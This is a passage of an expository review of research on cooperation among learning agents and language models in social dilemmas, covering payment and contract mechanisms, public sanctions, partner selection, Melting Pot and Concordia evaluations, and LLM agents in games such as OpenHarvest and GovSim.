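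These payments count in full as reward for the recipient's policy, but nothing is deducted from the reward for the payer's policy. Only the payer's incentive function is penalized, by an amount that depends on a weight the researchers choose. In Clean Up the weight was 0.0001, so a payment of 2 points counted as a loss of 0.0002. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it was zero. Yang and colleagues explain that a large weight drives payments to zero before the agents have learned what effect they have. But with weights this small, most of the points paid were not taken from any agent.

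Payments could still work in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, even if they were fully deducted from the payer's reward. With payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2 for R, S, T and P, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. A payment of between 1 and 2 points for cooperating would therefore leave both better off. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game, but their proof does not deduct payments from the payer's reward.

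LIO also assumes that an agent knows how its partners learn, or can estimate it from their observations, actions and rewards. Recipients can't refuse a payment, which makes abuse possible. When a LIO agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary learner, it paid the learner to cooperate and defected itself. Their combined game reward was about −3 a round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation.

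### Contracts

An agent that hasn't committed to a payment can keep the money after its partner cooperates. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites an earlier proof that voluntary gifts therefore can't change a game's Nash equilibria. The paper instead proposes a contract that the agents agree on before play starts.

One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents, which may depend on the state of the game and on everyone's actions. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game. If all accept, the rule applies automatically for the rest of the episode. The agents can still choose any action, but they can't avoid the transfers. Transfers only move reward between agents, so they don't add to the total.

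Take the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 for R, S, T and P, and a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points. The defector's 4 points become 2, and the cooperator's 0 also becomes 2:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 2 against a cooperator, while against a defector they earn 2 and 1. Greed and fear have both fallen from 1 to −1, so cooperation is the better choice either way, as it would be with any transfer above 1 point. The players have good reason to sign, since with the contract they can expect to cooperate, pay no fine and earn 3 points each, compared with 1 each without it.

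Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result, under four conditions:

- Every agent can see the whole state of the game.
- Only one agent may propose contracts.
- A contract takes effect only if all agents accept it.
- The proposer can choose any transfer rule, with transfers as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game. With at most 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100 points.

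Under these conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its own policy from any point in the game onwards. This rules out equilibria that depend on threats an agent wouldn't carry out.

The proof relies on the other agents rejecting any contract that leaves them worse off than having none. The proposer can therefore keep at most the group's total payoff minus what the others would get without a contract, so it does best by making that total as large as possible. It can do this with a contract that charges a fee for signing and imposes a ruinous fine on anyone who departs from the best joint plan.

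As a result, the proposer keeps the whole gain. In the example, the other player would get 1 point without a contract, so the proposer can add a signing fee of 2 points to the fine and end up with 5 points, leaving the other player with 1. Capping the transfers would make the outcome fairer but might lower the total. Letting several agents propose doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent may then harm the group to strengthen its position for a later negotiation.

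Transfers also help where reciprocity does little. In one of the games, cars block the road ahead of an ambulance. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while a car loses only 1. The cars gain nothing by making way, but a contract lets the ambulance compensate them.

Eight selfish agents with contracts learned to cooperate fully in a larger Prisoner's Dilemma and earned 8 points each, while agents without contracts defected and earned 1 each. Clean Up was harder. Its contracts offered an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it cleaned, paid in equal shares by the other agents. An agent can't judge such an offer until it has learned how everyone will behave under it, and an ordinary learning method did poorly with four or eight agents.

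Training therefore had two phases. For the first nine-tenths, agents played under randomly chosen contracts and learned what each was worth. They then kept their way of playing fixed and learned which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, groups in Clean Up and Harvest did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the group's total reward, except in Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and hardly any dilemma. They also did better than agents that could only give each other gifts.

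In one respect, the tests favoured contracts more than the theorem's conditions do. In the second phase of training, the chance of acceptance depended on only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, so in a group of eight, five had no say in each decision. The researchers also wrote the terms by hand. In Harvest, an agent owed a fine if it took an apple with fewer than four others within a radius of five. Because this rule already defined overharvesting, the agents only had to settle the size of the fine.

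### Punishment in public

Punishment can work without a signed agreement, and a fine, unlike withdrawn cooperation, can target only the defector. In the earlier public goods game, a player gains 40 cents by keeping a dollar instead of contributing it. A $1 fine makes this unprofitable if players who keep the dollar are fined more than 40% of the time. But if fining someone costs even 10 cents, each selfish player would rather leave it to someone else. The group also has to agree on what deserves a fine.

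Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tried to solve both problems by making punishment public. Their agents can zap one another with a beam. When an agent has another in range, zapping it counts as disapproval and not zapping it counts as approval. All agents receive a record of every decision, including what the deciding agent saw at the time.

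Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. Agents also get an intrinsic reward for punishing what the group punishes, so they aren't purely selfish. This reward is meant to overcome their reluctance to give up other rewards in order to punish, but it doesn't specify which behaviour to punish.

The agents learn from one another whom to zap. If they happen to zap free-riders slightly more often than cleaners early in training, their classifiers learn the difference and the agents zap free-riders more, which strengthens the pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. They report that in two complex collective action games, it reduced free-riding, helped agents settle on the same way of cooperating and raised their returns.

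The same process can strengthen a useless or harmful norm, because the classifier learns what the group punishes, whether or not the punishment benefits the group. The definition of approval adds some noise, since an agent that doesn't fire because it is picking apples is recorded as approving of everyone in range. Misbehaviour was also unusually easy to spot, because the agents changed colour according to what they had recently done, so others could punish an offence they hadn't seen.

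The method's main advantage is that agents can keep their rewards private. Companies may not want to disclose their agents' rewards, and inequity aversion would require people to report theirs from moment to moment, which they can't do. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of traffic, where human drivers and self-driving cars could both honk at bad driving.

A central authority could do the punishing instead. Long (2019) proposed this in *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis inspired by Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a state of war by submitting to a sovereign. In Long's Civilization Game, Q-learners take account of how others learn and can establish, by majority vote, a Sovereign that changes their rewards. Long reports that they came to cooperate.

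A ruler with full control over rewards can remove almost any social dilemma, so the vote is the more interesting part of the proposal. Researchers have since studied elected leaders among language-model agents. The thesis quotes Hobbes's remark that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words" to make the need for enforcement explicit.

### Choosing a partner

Agents that can choose their partners don't need fines, because they can avoid defectors. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested this with a population of Q-learners that played the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, every agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and chose one to play with. The chosen agent couldn't refuse. Each agent learned only from its own points, using one network to choose partners and another to play.

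When agents choose their partners, those with a good record play more games. A cooperator that chooses one partner and is chosen by two others earns 9 points in a round if everyone cooperates, while a defector that nobody chooses plays only once and earns at most 4.

The agents discovered this slowly. Anastassacos and colleagues describe four phases, averaged over 14 runs:

1. For about 2,500 episodes, agents chose partners badly and nearly all learned to defect.
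2. They then learned to find cooperators, mainly in order to exploit them. But cooperators were also chosen more often, which began to make cooperation worthwhile.
3. From about episode 5,000, agents increasingly defected against partners that had defected in their last game, and exploitation fell sharply. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game.
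4. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played tit-for-tat and the population was largely stable.

When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and never recovered.

Unlike in the two-player version, a tit-for-tat agent here responds to what its partner last did to anyone, so it may punish a defection against a third party. The punishment goes on its own record as a defection, which makes others less likely to choose it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most in the third phase. But they depended on the tit-for-tat agents, without which defectors would have exploited them freely.

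The result also depended on how often agents acted at random. Agents that did so too rarely failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes, while those that did so too often passed through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end.

Partner choice works as an incentive only if agents want to be chosen. With the payoffs Yang and colleagues used, which were all 0 or less, an agent would lose points or at best earn nothing from each extra game, so a bad reputation would be an advantage. The agents also had to see a reliable record in which each past move was clearly cooperation or defection. In Clean Up, that record would have to summarise hundreds of steps of movement, and an agent that rejected its neighbours as partners would still share a river with them.

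### A comparison with language models

Reinforcement learners usually have to be built for a particular mechanism, which makes it difficult to compare mechanisms. Language models can read the rules of any mechanism and try to follow them, so *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms using the same six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

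Besides contracts, they tested three mechanisms:

- Repetition, where the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- Reputation, where players meet random partners and see some of their history. In one version they also see the history of their partners' earlier partners.
- Mediation, where players can let a third party choose for them according to a plan that everyone knows.

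A mediator might cooperate on behalf of two players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player that delegates alone. This means a player that delegates can't be exploited, and a player that wants its partner's cooperation has to delegate too. The models themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of 1,000 steps in which models that scored well became more common.

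| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best, but their lead over mediation and repetition disappeared once the weaker models had become rare. Much of that lead therefore reflects how well the weaker models handled each mechanism. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was in their interest, but they had less trouble with a contract already in force.

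Contracts also distributed the points unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues would lead one to expect this kind of inequality, although here every model could make a proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each mechanism can support cooperation as an equilibrium, given enough repetition and, for reputation, enough history. But they note that everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium, because if two players both reject, neither can bring the contract into force alone. This is a practical problem for any contract that needs unanimous consent, and a reason for more caution about the claim that every equilibrium with contracts is optimal.

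One likely reason reputation worked less well than partner choice is that the language models in the reputation experiments met partners at random, so a good record didn't bring them more games. It helped only if later partners chose to reward it, and they rarely did. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

The four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. In each, the players make one choice from a short list, so a contract can name the action it forbids, and a mediator can carry out the cooperative action without learning it. Tewolde and colleagues leave sequential social dilemmas to future work, so the ranking may not hold in a game like Clean Up.

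### Enforcement, observation and trust

The methods differ in what they require from the world around the agents:

| Method | Enforcement | Observation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | A way to transfer reward, but no binding promise | Partners' actions and how they learn | The payer will keep paying |
| Contracts | Automatic transfers | The state and usually everyone's actions | The enforcer will apply the agreed terms |
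| Public sanctions | A penalty that agents can impose on each other | Every sanction and what led to it | Others will punish too, and for good reasons |
| Choice of partner | Freedom to choose | Each candidate's recent behaviour | The record is accurate and predicts future behaviour |
| Mediation | A mediator that can act for the players | Who has delegated | The mediator will follow its published plan |

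Contracts reduce the need for agents to trust one another, but the agents must trust whoever enforces the terms. The enforcer also needs good evidence of who broke them. If several agents may have stripped a patch of apples and nobody can tell which, the enforcer can't fine the right one. Christoffersen and colleagues show that seeing the state before and after each step is enough evidence if every possible deviation leaves a distinct trace. Agents with a narrow view of a large map would rarely have evidence that clear.

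Partner choice needs the least enforcement, but agents must be able to leave their partners. They can't in the games Clean Up and Harvest, so the remaining options are payments, contracts and sanctions. Payments suit a pair in which one agent clearly benefits from the other's work. In a larger group they create a new public goods problem. In Clean Up, for example, everyone who picks apples gains when someone else pays the cleaner. A contract avoids this by making all the pickers contribute.

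## Do cooperative policies survive contact with unfamiliar partners?

Most of the agents described so far learned to cooperate with partners that were learning alongside them, and researchers then tested them with those same partners, a setup called self-play. A high score in self-play shows that the agents have learned to work together, but they may rely on a convention that unfamiliar partners don't follow.

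*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) measured how well agents do with unfamiliar partners in a game where eight players collect coloured items and earn points for meeting someone with the same colour. Agents that had trained together averaged 4.4 points each. When one of them joined seven strangers that all collected the same colour, it averaged 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6 points, depending on the colour. Agents trained among those strangers averaged between 3.2 and 3.7, so the newcomer lost points by not adopting the local colour.

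In a social dilemma, unfamiliar partners may also defect. Du and colleagues write that an agent must be able to reciprocate with like-minded partners, resist exploitation by others and work out whom it can trust.

### How Melting Pot tests agents

Melting Pot, the DeepMind test suite that produced these results, separates a game from its players. The game, with its map and rules, is called the "substrate". The agents being tested are the "focal population", and the unfamiliar agents they meet are the "background population". A "scenario" is a substrate combined with a background population.

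Focal agents can train in the game for as long as the experimenter likes, but they never train with the background players, and they don't learn during the test. There are three main kinds of scenario:

- In resident mode, focal agents are the majority. This tests whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers.
- In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the strangers' conventions.
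- In universalization mode, there are no strangers, and every player is a copy of the same focal agent. This tests what happens if everyone behaves alike.

Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to that of a self-driving car company, which can't know whether its cars will make up a small minority of the traffic or most of it.

The 2021 version had 21 games and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

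### One Clean Up scenario from start to finish

In one resident-mode scenario from 2021, six focal agents play Clean Up with a stranger, a "suspicious reciprocator" that cleans the river only while at least two others do.

1. The designers build the stranger. For conditional behaviour like this, they train a network to pursue whichever goal it receives, such as cleaning or eating. A short hand-written program then sets the goal according to what the other players do. The designers watch candidates for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that don't behave as intended.
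2. The experimenter trains seven focal agents together in ordinary Clean Up for a billion steps. They never meet the stranger.
3. For each test episode, the experimenter fills six places by drawing at random from the seven agents, and the stranger takes the last place. The same agent can fill several places. This penalises groups that rely on specialists. If only two of the seven agents ever cleaned, for example, a draw of six would contain fewer than two cleaners 45% of the time.
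4. The players act for 1,000 steps. Two cleaners are usually the most efficient number, but if two focal agents clean, the stranger joins them. If one focal agent then leaves because three cleaners are too many, the stranger leaves too, and the remaining cleaner can't keep the apples growing quickly. The focal agents do best to put up with three cleaners.
5. The raw result is the average return of the six focal players. The stranger's apples don't count.
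6. The final score rescales this result so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1.

The next table shows results for agents trained with V-MPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm. It also includes an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter", which trains directly in the scenario on its own reward.

| Agent | Apples per focal player | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.4 | 0 |
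| V-MPO, own reward | 21.3 | 0.01 |
| Exploiter | 126.1 | 0.52 |
| V-MPO, group's reward | 224.7 | 1 |

The exploiter scored much lower than the agents trained on the group's reward, because it was selfish in a game that requires cooperation. Its score should have been a rough upper limit, since it was the only agent that had trained with the unfamiliar partner.

The same group-reward agents did badly in universalization mode, where all seven players were copies of one agent. They averaged only 13.5 apples, compared with 188.6 when they played with the partners they had trained with. They had probably learned to divide the work, so a group of identical cleaners or identical pickers collected few apples.

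### When training for the group backfires

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, each in a version that maximised the agent's own reward and a version that maximised the group's. Overall, the group-reward agents did worse with strangers, even in some games where they had done much better in self-play, but Clean Up was an exception.

Training agents on the group's reward can make it hard to tell whose actions earned the reward (the credit assignment problem), and can produce lazy agents, which do little because their teammates earn the reward for them. Agents trained this way also meet only cooperative partners, so they don't learn to protect themselves from defectors.

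Commons Harvest fits the last explanation well. Sixteen agents trained on the group's reward with A3C, a policy gradient algorithm, collected 51.2 apples each in self-play. When strangers that overharvested and often fired their beams replaced two of the agents, the average for the rest fell to 16.4. With six replaced, it fell to 5.5. Agents trained on their own reward collected about 16 apples in all three cases. Their scores had little room to fall, because even in self-play they collected fewer apples than agents that moved at random (30.0).

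The Prisoner's Dilemma results are harder to explain. In this version, eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" items, and fire a beam at another player to interact. Both players then score according to the standard payoffs, which are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator when the two meet. Each player's move is the mix of items it holds, so a player with three cooperate items and one defect item scores 3.25 against a player holding only cooperate items, who scores 2.25.

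The table shows the average return of focal agents trained with A3C.

| Partners | Own reward | Group's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents from the same training run | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Seven unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Two unconditional cooperators and five focal agents | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Two defectors and five focal agents | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Four strangers that seek out cooperators, and three focal agents | 8.2 | 3.2 |
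| Seven strangers that retaliate after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| Seven strangers that retaliate after one defection | 32.9 | 9.1 |

Across the six settings with strangers, agents trained on their own reward averaged 23.7 points, compared with 7.8 for agents trained on the group's reward. The gap was small when the strangers were defectors. It was largest when a single focal agent met seven strangers that started out cooperating, because the selfish agent could exploit them.

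The group-reward agent earned only 5.7 points among unconditional cooperators, compared with 20.0 in self-play. Exploitation doesn't explain this gap, but slow firing might. After an interaction, the player with the lower reward leaves the game for 200 steps, and in a tie the player hit by the beam leaves. An agent that fires more slowly than its unfamiliar partners could therefore spend much of the episode out of play, even if everyone cooperates.

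The ranking also depends on whose scores are counted. Leibo and colleagues found that background players usually earned more when playing with group-reward agents. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the group-reward agents had not learned to do their share of the work.

Training with more varied partners might give agents both skills. Du and colleagues describe one approach, in which an agent learns a policy for each of several types of partner, then identifies a stranger's type from its actions. This should work best when the stranger resembles one of the known types. Research on adapting to partners still uses *Melting Pot*. For example, *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other *Melting Pot* games, with previously trained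 teammates.

### Who chooses the strangers?

A Melting Pot score measures how well agents do with the particular unfamiliar partners its designers built. In one version of Commons Harvest, two agents have to guard the two entrances to a room and share the apples inside. The designers wanted to test whether agents could trust a partner. Existing agents rarely learned to be trustworthy, so the designers penalised the background agents in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. These partners guard one entrance and eat only from their own half. A focal agent that shares fairly in another way, such as taking turns across the whole room, might clash with them.

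Some scenarios reward exploitation by design. According to the 2021 descriptions, a rational visitor among unconditional cooperators should defect, and a visitor among altruistic cleaners should eat apples and leave the cleaning to them. Both scenarios are reasonable tests of whether an agent can recognise its situation, but a high score in them is not evidence of cooperation.

When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022, group-reward agents again did worse overall, but this time they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma game, Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. A3C, by then renamed ACB, moved from last place to first among the algorithms. The researchers had added scenarios, retuned the algorithms and given A3C a component that rescales rewards, so it is unclear which change reversed the Prisoner's Dilemma result.

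The rescaled scores can mislead too. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, though none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers.

### What won the Melting Pot contest

In 2023, more than 100 teams entered a contest based on four of the games. They could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers kept another 51 for the final ranking. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report that 8 of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline.

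The winning entry used only hand-written rules, with a separate set for each game. In Clean Up, its agents first lined up along the west wall, which let them recognise one another. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to pick apples. A cleaner switched to apples when it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or had seen enough other players in the water. Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which focal agents used a similar line-up to get strangers to start cleaning, then ate apples while the strangers cleaned.

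In Territory, another of the games, players claim walls for reward, and a player shot out of the game never returns. The winning agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger and later tried to shoot it. Videos of the contest show two focal agents removing the only stranger and then sharing the land.

The score rewards focal agents for removing a stranger and taking its land because it omits the strangers' returns. Suppose nine players could share land worth 900 points equally, so that each gets 100. If eight focal agents remove the ninth player, a stranger, and divide its land equally, each gets 112.5. Their score rises by 12.5%, although the total is still 900 and the stranger gets nothing.

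The other successful teams used methods such as reinforcement learning with extra rewards and reinforcement learning combined with imitation. One of the top six teams combined neural networks with prior strategies for each game. It also included a selfish player in its Clean Up training so that its agents would have to adapt to selfish behavior. Its agents, too, used their opening moves in Territory to distinguish familiar partners from unfamiliar ones.

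Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of hand-written rules partly to the simplicity of the games, since a team could watch where its agents failed and adjust the rules. They think trained agents might do better in games with less obvious rules. The winner also owed its place to strong results in a few games, and it was the weakest at the Prisoner's Dilemma among eight entries that the organisers analysed in detail.

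The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the focal agents' returns. Teams with high returns often left the background players with low returns, especially when those teams used hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that they should have used several measures of welfare, scored each game separately and made the final scenarios less similar to the public ones.

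### From games to stories

The next contest tested language-model agents in Concordia, a framework for simulated worlds in which agents act and communicate in ordinary language. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) compares these worlds to tabletop role-playing games. An automated game master determines the result of each attempted action, sends the agents their observations and calculates the scores.

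*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings: friends choosing a pub, haggling, state formation, collective action by workers, and a reality show. The contest kept Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes. Its background characters followed patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional cooperation.

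Teams wrote only the code around a language model they didn't train or choose, so richer teams couldn't win by using a more powerful model. The code could store memories, do calculations or organise what the agent had observed. Teams developed their agents in public scenarios, and the organisers then used Elo ratings to rank the agents in new scenarios. The top five agents then played with one another to decide the winner.

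To avoid rewarding exploitation, Smith and colleagues designed scenarios in which an agent can do well only by finding gains that it shares with others. They classified strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative in advance and scored each agent by the proportion of players that cooperate with each other. This addresses a weakness of the earlier contest but gives the designers even more influence, because they choose both the unfamiliar partners and what counts as cooperation.

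Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but agents struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. This may be because a negotiator often faces someone who already wants a deal, while an organiser of collective action has to win over people who would rather let others take the risk. The contest took place in 2024, so the agents were built on older language models.

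## How do language models play these games without being trained on them?

A language model can play a sequential social dilemma without being trained on it, because it can read the rules. It needs only a program that describes the map in text and turns its replies into moves. In the tests so far, language models have worked out hidden rules and divided up work, but most have also drifted into free-riding or used up shared resources. The cause of these failures is harder to determine. A model may strip an orchard because doing so earns it more reward, because of how the prompt states its goal, because it is continuing a familiar story, or because it can't find its way around the map.

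### From a grid to a prompt

For example, in the set-up that Guo and colleagues used for OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, a program sends each agent the rules of the game and a description of its situation at every step. The description includes a map of the 11 by 11 squares around the agent, with codes such as "AP" for an apple, and a list of the available actions with the immediate effect of each. The model replies with one action, a short reason and at most one change to its notes. If the reply is invalid, the agent stands still for that step.

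Each query is independent, so the model's only information about earlier play is what the current prompt contains. The program therefore keeps a record of what the agent has discovered, what it did recently and what it saw others do. The agent keeps its own notes for conclusions and plans. After each round of play, called a trial, it rewrites these notes as a short list, and only this list and the program's record carry over. The model's weights never change, so all learning happens through this text.

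The method requires many queries. Five agents playing five trials of 400 steps need 10,000, which is probably one reason such experiments include so few runs.

### Tens of millions of rule sets

In OpenCleanup, an agent must make a tool before it can clean the river, which it does by picking up two basic tools in the right order. There are four kinds of basic tool and an agent may pick up the same kind twice, so there are 16 ordered pairs. Seven of these pairs make working tools. One tool turns dark waste into medium waste, another turns medium waste into light waste, and each of the other five clears light waste of one colour. The program assigns these effects to pairs at random, which gives 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. Agents have to make tools and fire them at the river to find out what each one does.

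In OpenHarvest, apples have different colours and go through three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules determine how many points an apple is worth at each stage and how fast a new one grows after an agent eats it. But the prompt does explain the rule that creates the dilemma, which is that a patch eaten bare never recovers during the trial, so ignorance of this rule can't explain why a team strips its orchard.

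Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies: GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and five open models. Each team played three episodes of each game. Each episode had its own map and hidden rules, which stayed the same for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The agents couldn't talk to one another, and each was told in its prompt that only the apples it ate counted towards its score.

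### Fewer cleaners and empty orchards

Almost every model did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first, because its agents already knew some working tools. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleared their first waste at step 58 in the first trial and at about step 11 in later ones. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most and kept its gains, while the returns of several other models peaked in the second trial and then declined.

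To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²)

Here sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. If all five clean equally, the result is 5. If one does 60% and two others do 20% each, the result is 1/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 2.3. This result fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning to use the tools.

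A fall does not always mean free-riding, so the researchers also compared total cleaning in the second and fifth trials. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level and their returns held or rose, which suggests specialisation. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and got lower returns, which suggests free-riding. In one trial with GPT-6-Luna, an agent cleared 49 squares of waste and ate no apples, while a teammate ate 39 apples without entering the river. The teammate wrote in its notes that going straight to the orchard had worked well, and when several agents conclude this, too few are left to clean.

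In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the end of every trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchards productive for much longer than other teams, but even they did worse after the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of their agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because other agents would take the apples. Those other agents were copies of the same model, but the prompt didn't include this information.

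The table shows the results for OpenHarvest.

| Model | Payoffs known after five trials | Apples eaten at their most valuable stage | Points per apple | Points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
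| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash knew as many payoffs as Claude Opus 5.5 but scored a third less, so knowing the rules was not enough. Restraint was only part of Claude's advantage. Dividing the table's points per agent by its points per apple gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and about 14 for each agent of the other models. Claude's lead over most models came more from picking apples at the right stage, which would help a selfish agent too.

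### One restrained model among four others

Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5 in mixed teams with one agent from each of four other models: GPT-6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most from the mixed team. The mixed teams still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

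In OpenHarvest, by contrast, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow. One of its agents noted, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The mixed team emptied the orchard about as fast as teams of the weaker models did, and Claude's score dropped to their level. Agents could zap a rival out of play for 12 steps, but another Claude agent recorded that zapping the worst offender once or twice hadn't stopped it.

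The difference between the games fits their incentives, since a single agent can clean enough to keep apples growing but can't protect an orchard from four others that strip it. Claude may also have cleaned out of self-interest, because the Schelling diagram for OpenCleanup showed greed but no fear, which suggests that an agent among free-riders may benefit from cleaning. Determining whether Claude sacrificed anything would require knowing what it would have earned in the same team if it had stopped cleaning.

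These results come from only three maps and sets of hidden rules per game. If a change were due to chance, with each episode equally likely to go either way, all three would still go the same way a quarter of the time. The five trials in an episode add less evidence than five independent trials would, because agents carry their notes from one to the next. The most secure result is that single-model teams exhausted the orchard in all 120 of their trials. The claims about mixed teams depend on only three episodes per game, and small gaps between models mean little. The models also ran with different settings. For example, DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning was switched off because it tended to run too long.

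### A lake without a map

Many tests of language models leave out the map and keep only the shared resource, much as the Concordia contest replaced movement with conversation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best known of these tests. In its main scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good.

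With h tons in the lake, the group can take h/2 without shrinking the stock, because the remaining half doubles to h. A full lake therefore supports 10 tons per agent each month, or 120 tons per agent over a 12-month run. If all five agents take 20 tons each in the first month, they get nothing afterwards.

Most 2024 models quickly used up the shared resource. Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku, for example, never got past the first month. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). That share fell to 33.3% when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents. Communication reduced overuse by 21%.

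Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Agents given this prompt sustained the resource for significantly longer. But the prompt also included the limit above which the stock would shrink if everyone took that much. It may have helped because agents no longer had to calculate this limit, rather than because it made them reason morally.

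*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per setting. Large models could sustain the lake with or without the extra sentence, while small ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them, the opposite of what happened to Claude in OpenHarvest. One possible reason for the difference is that GovSim agents can talk and see every catch, so a restrained agent can argue for a limit and notice who exceeds it.

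### Electing a leader

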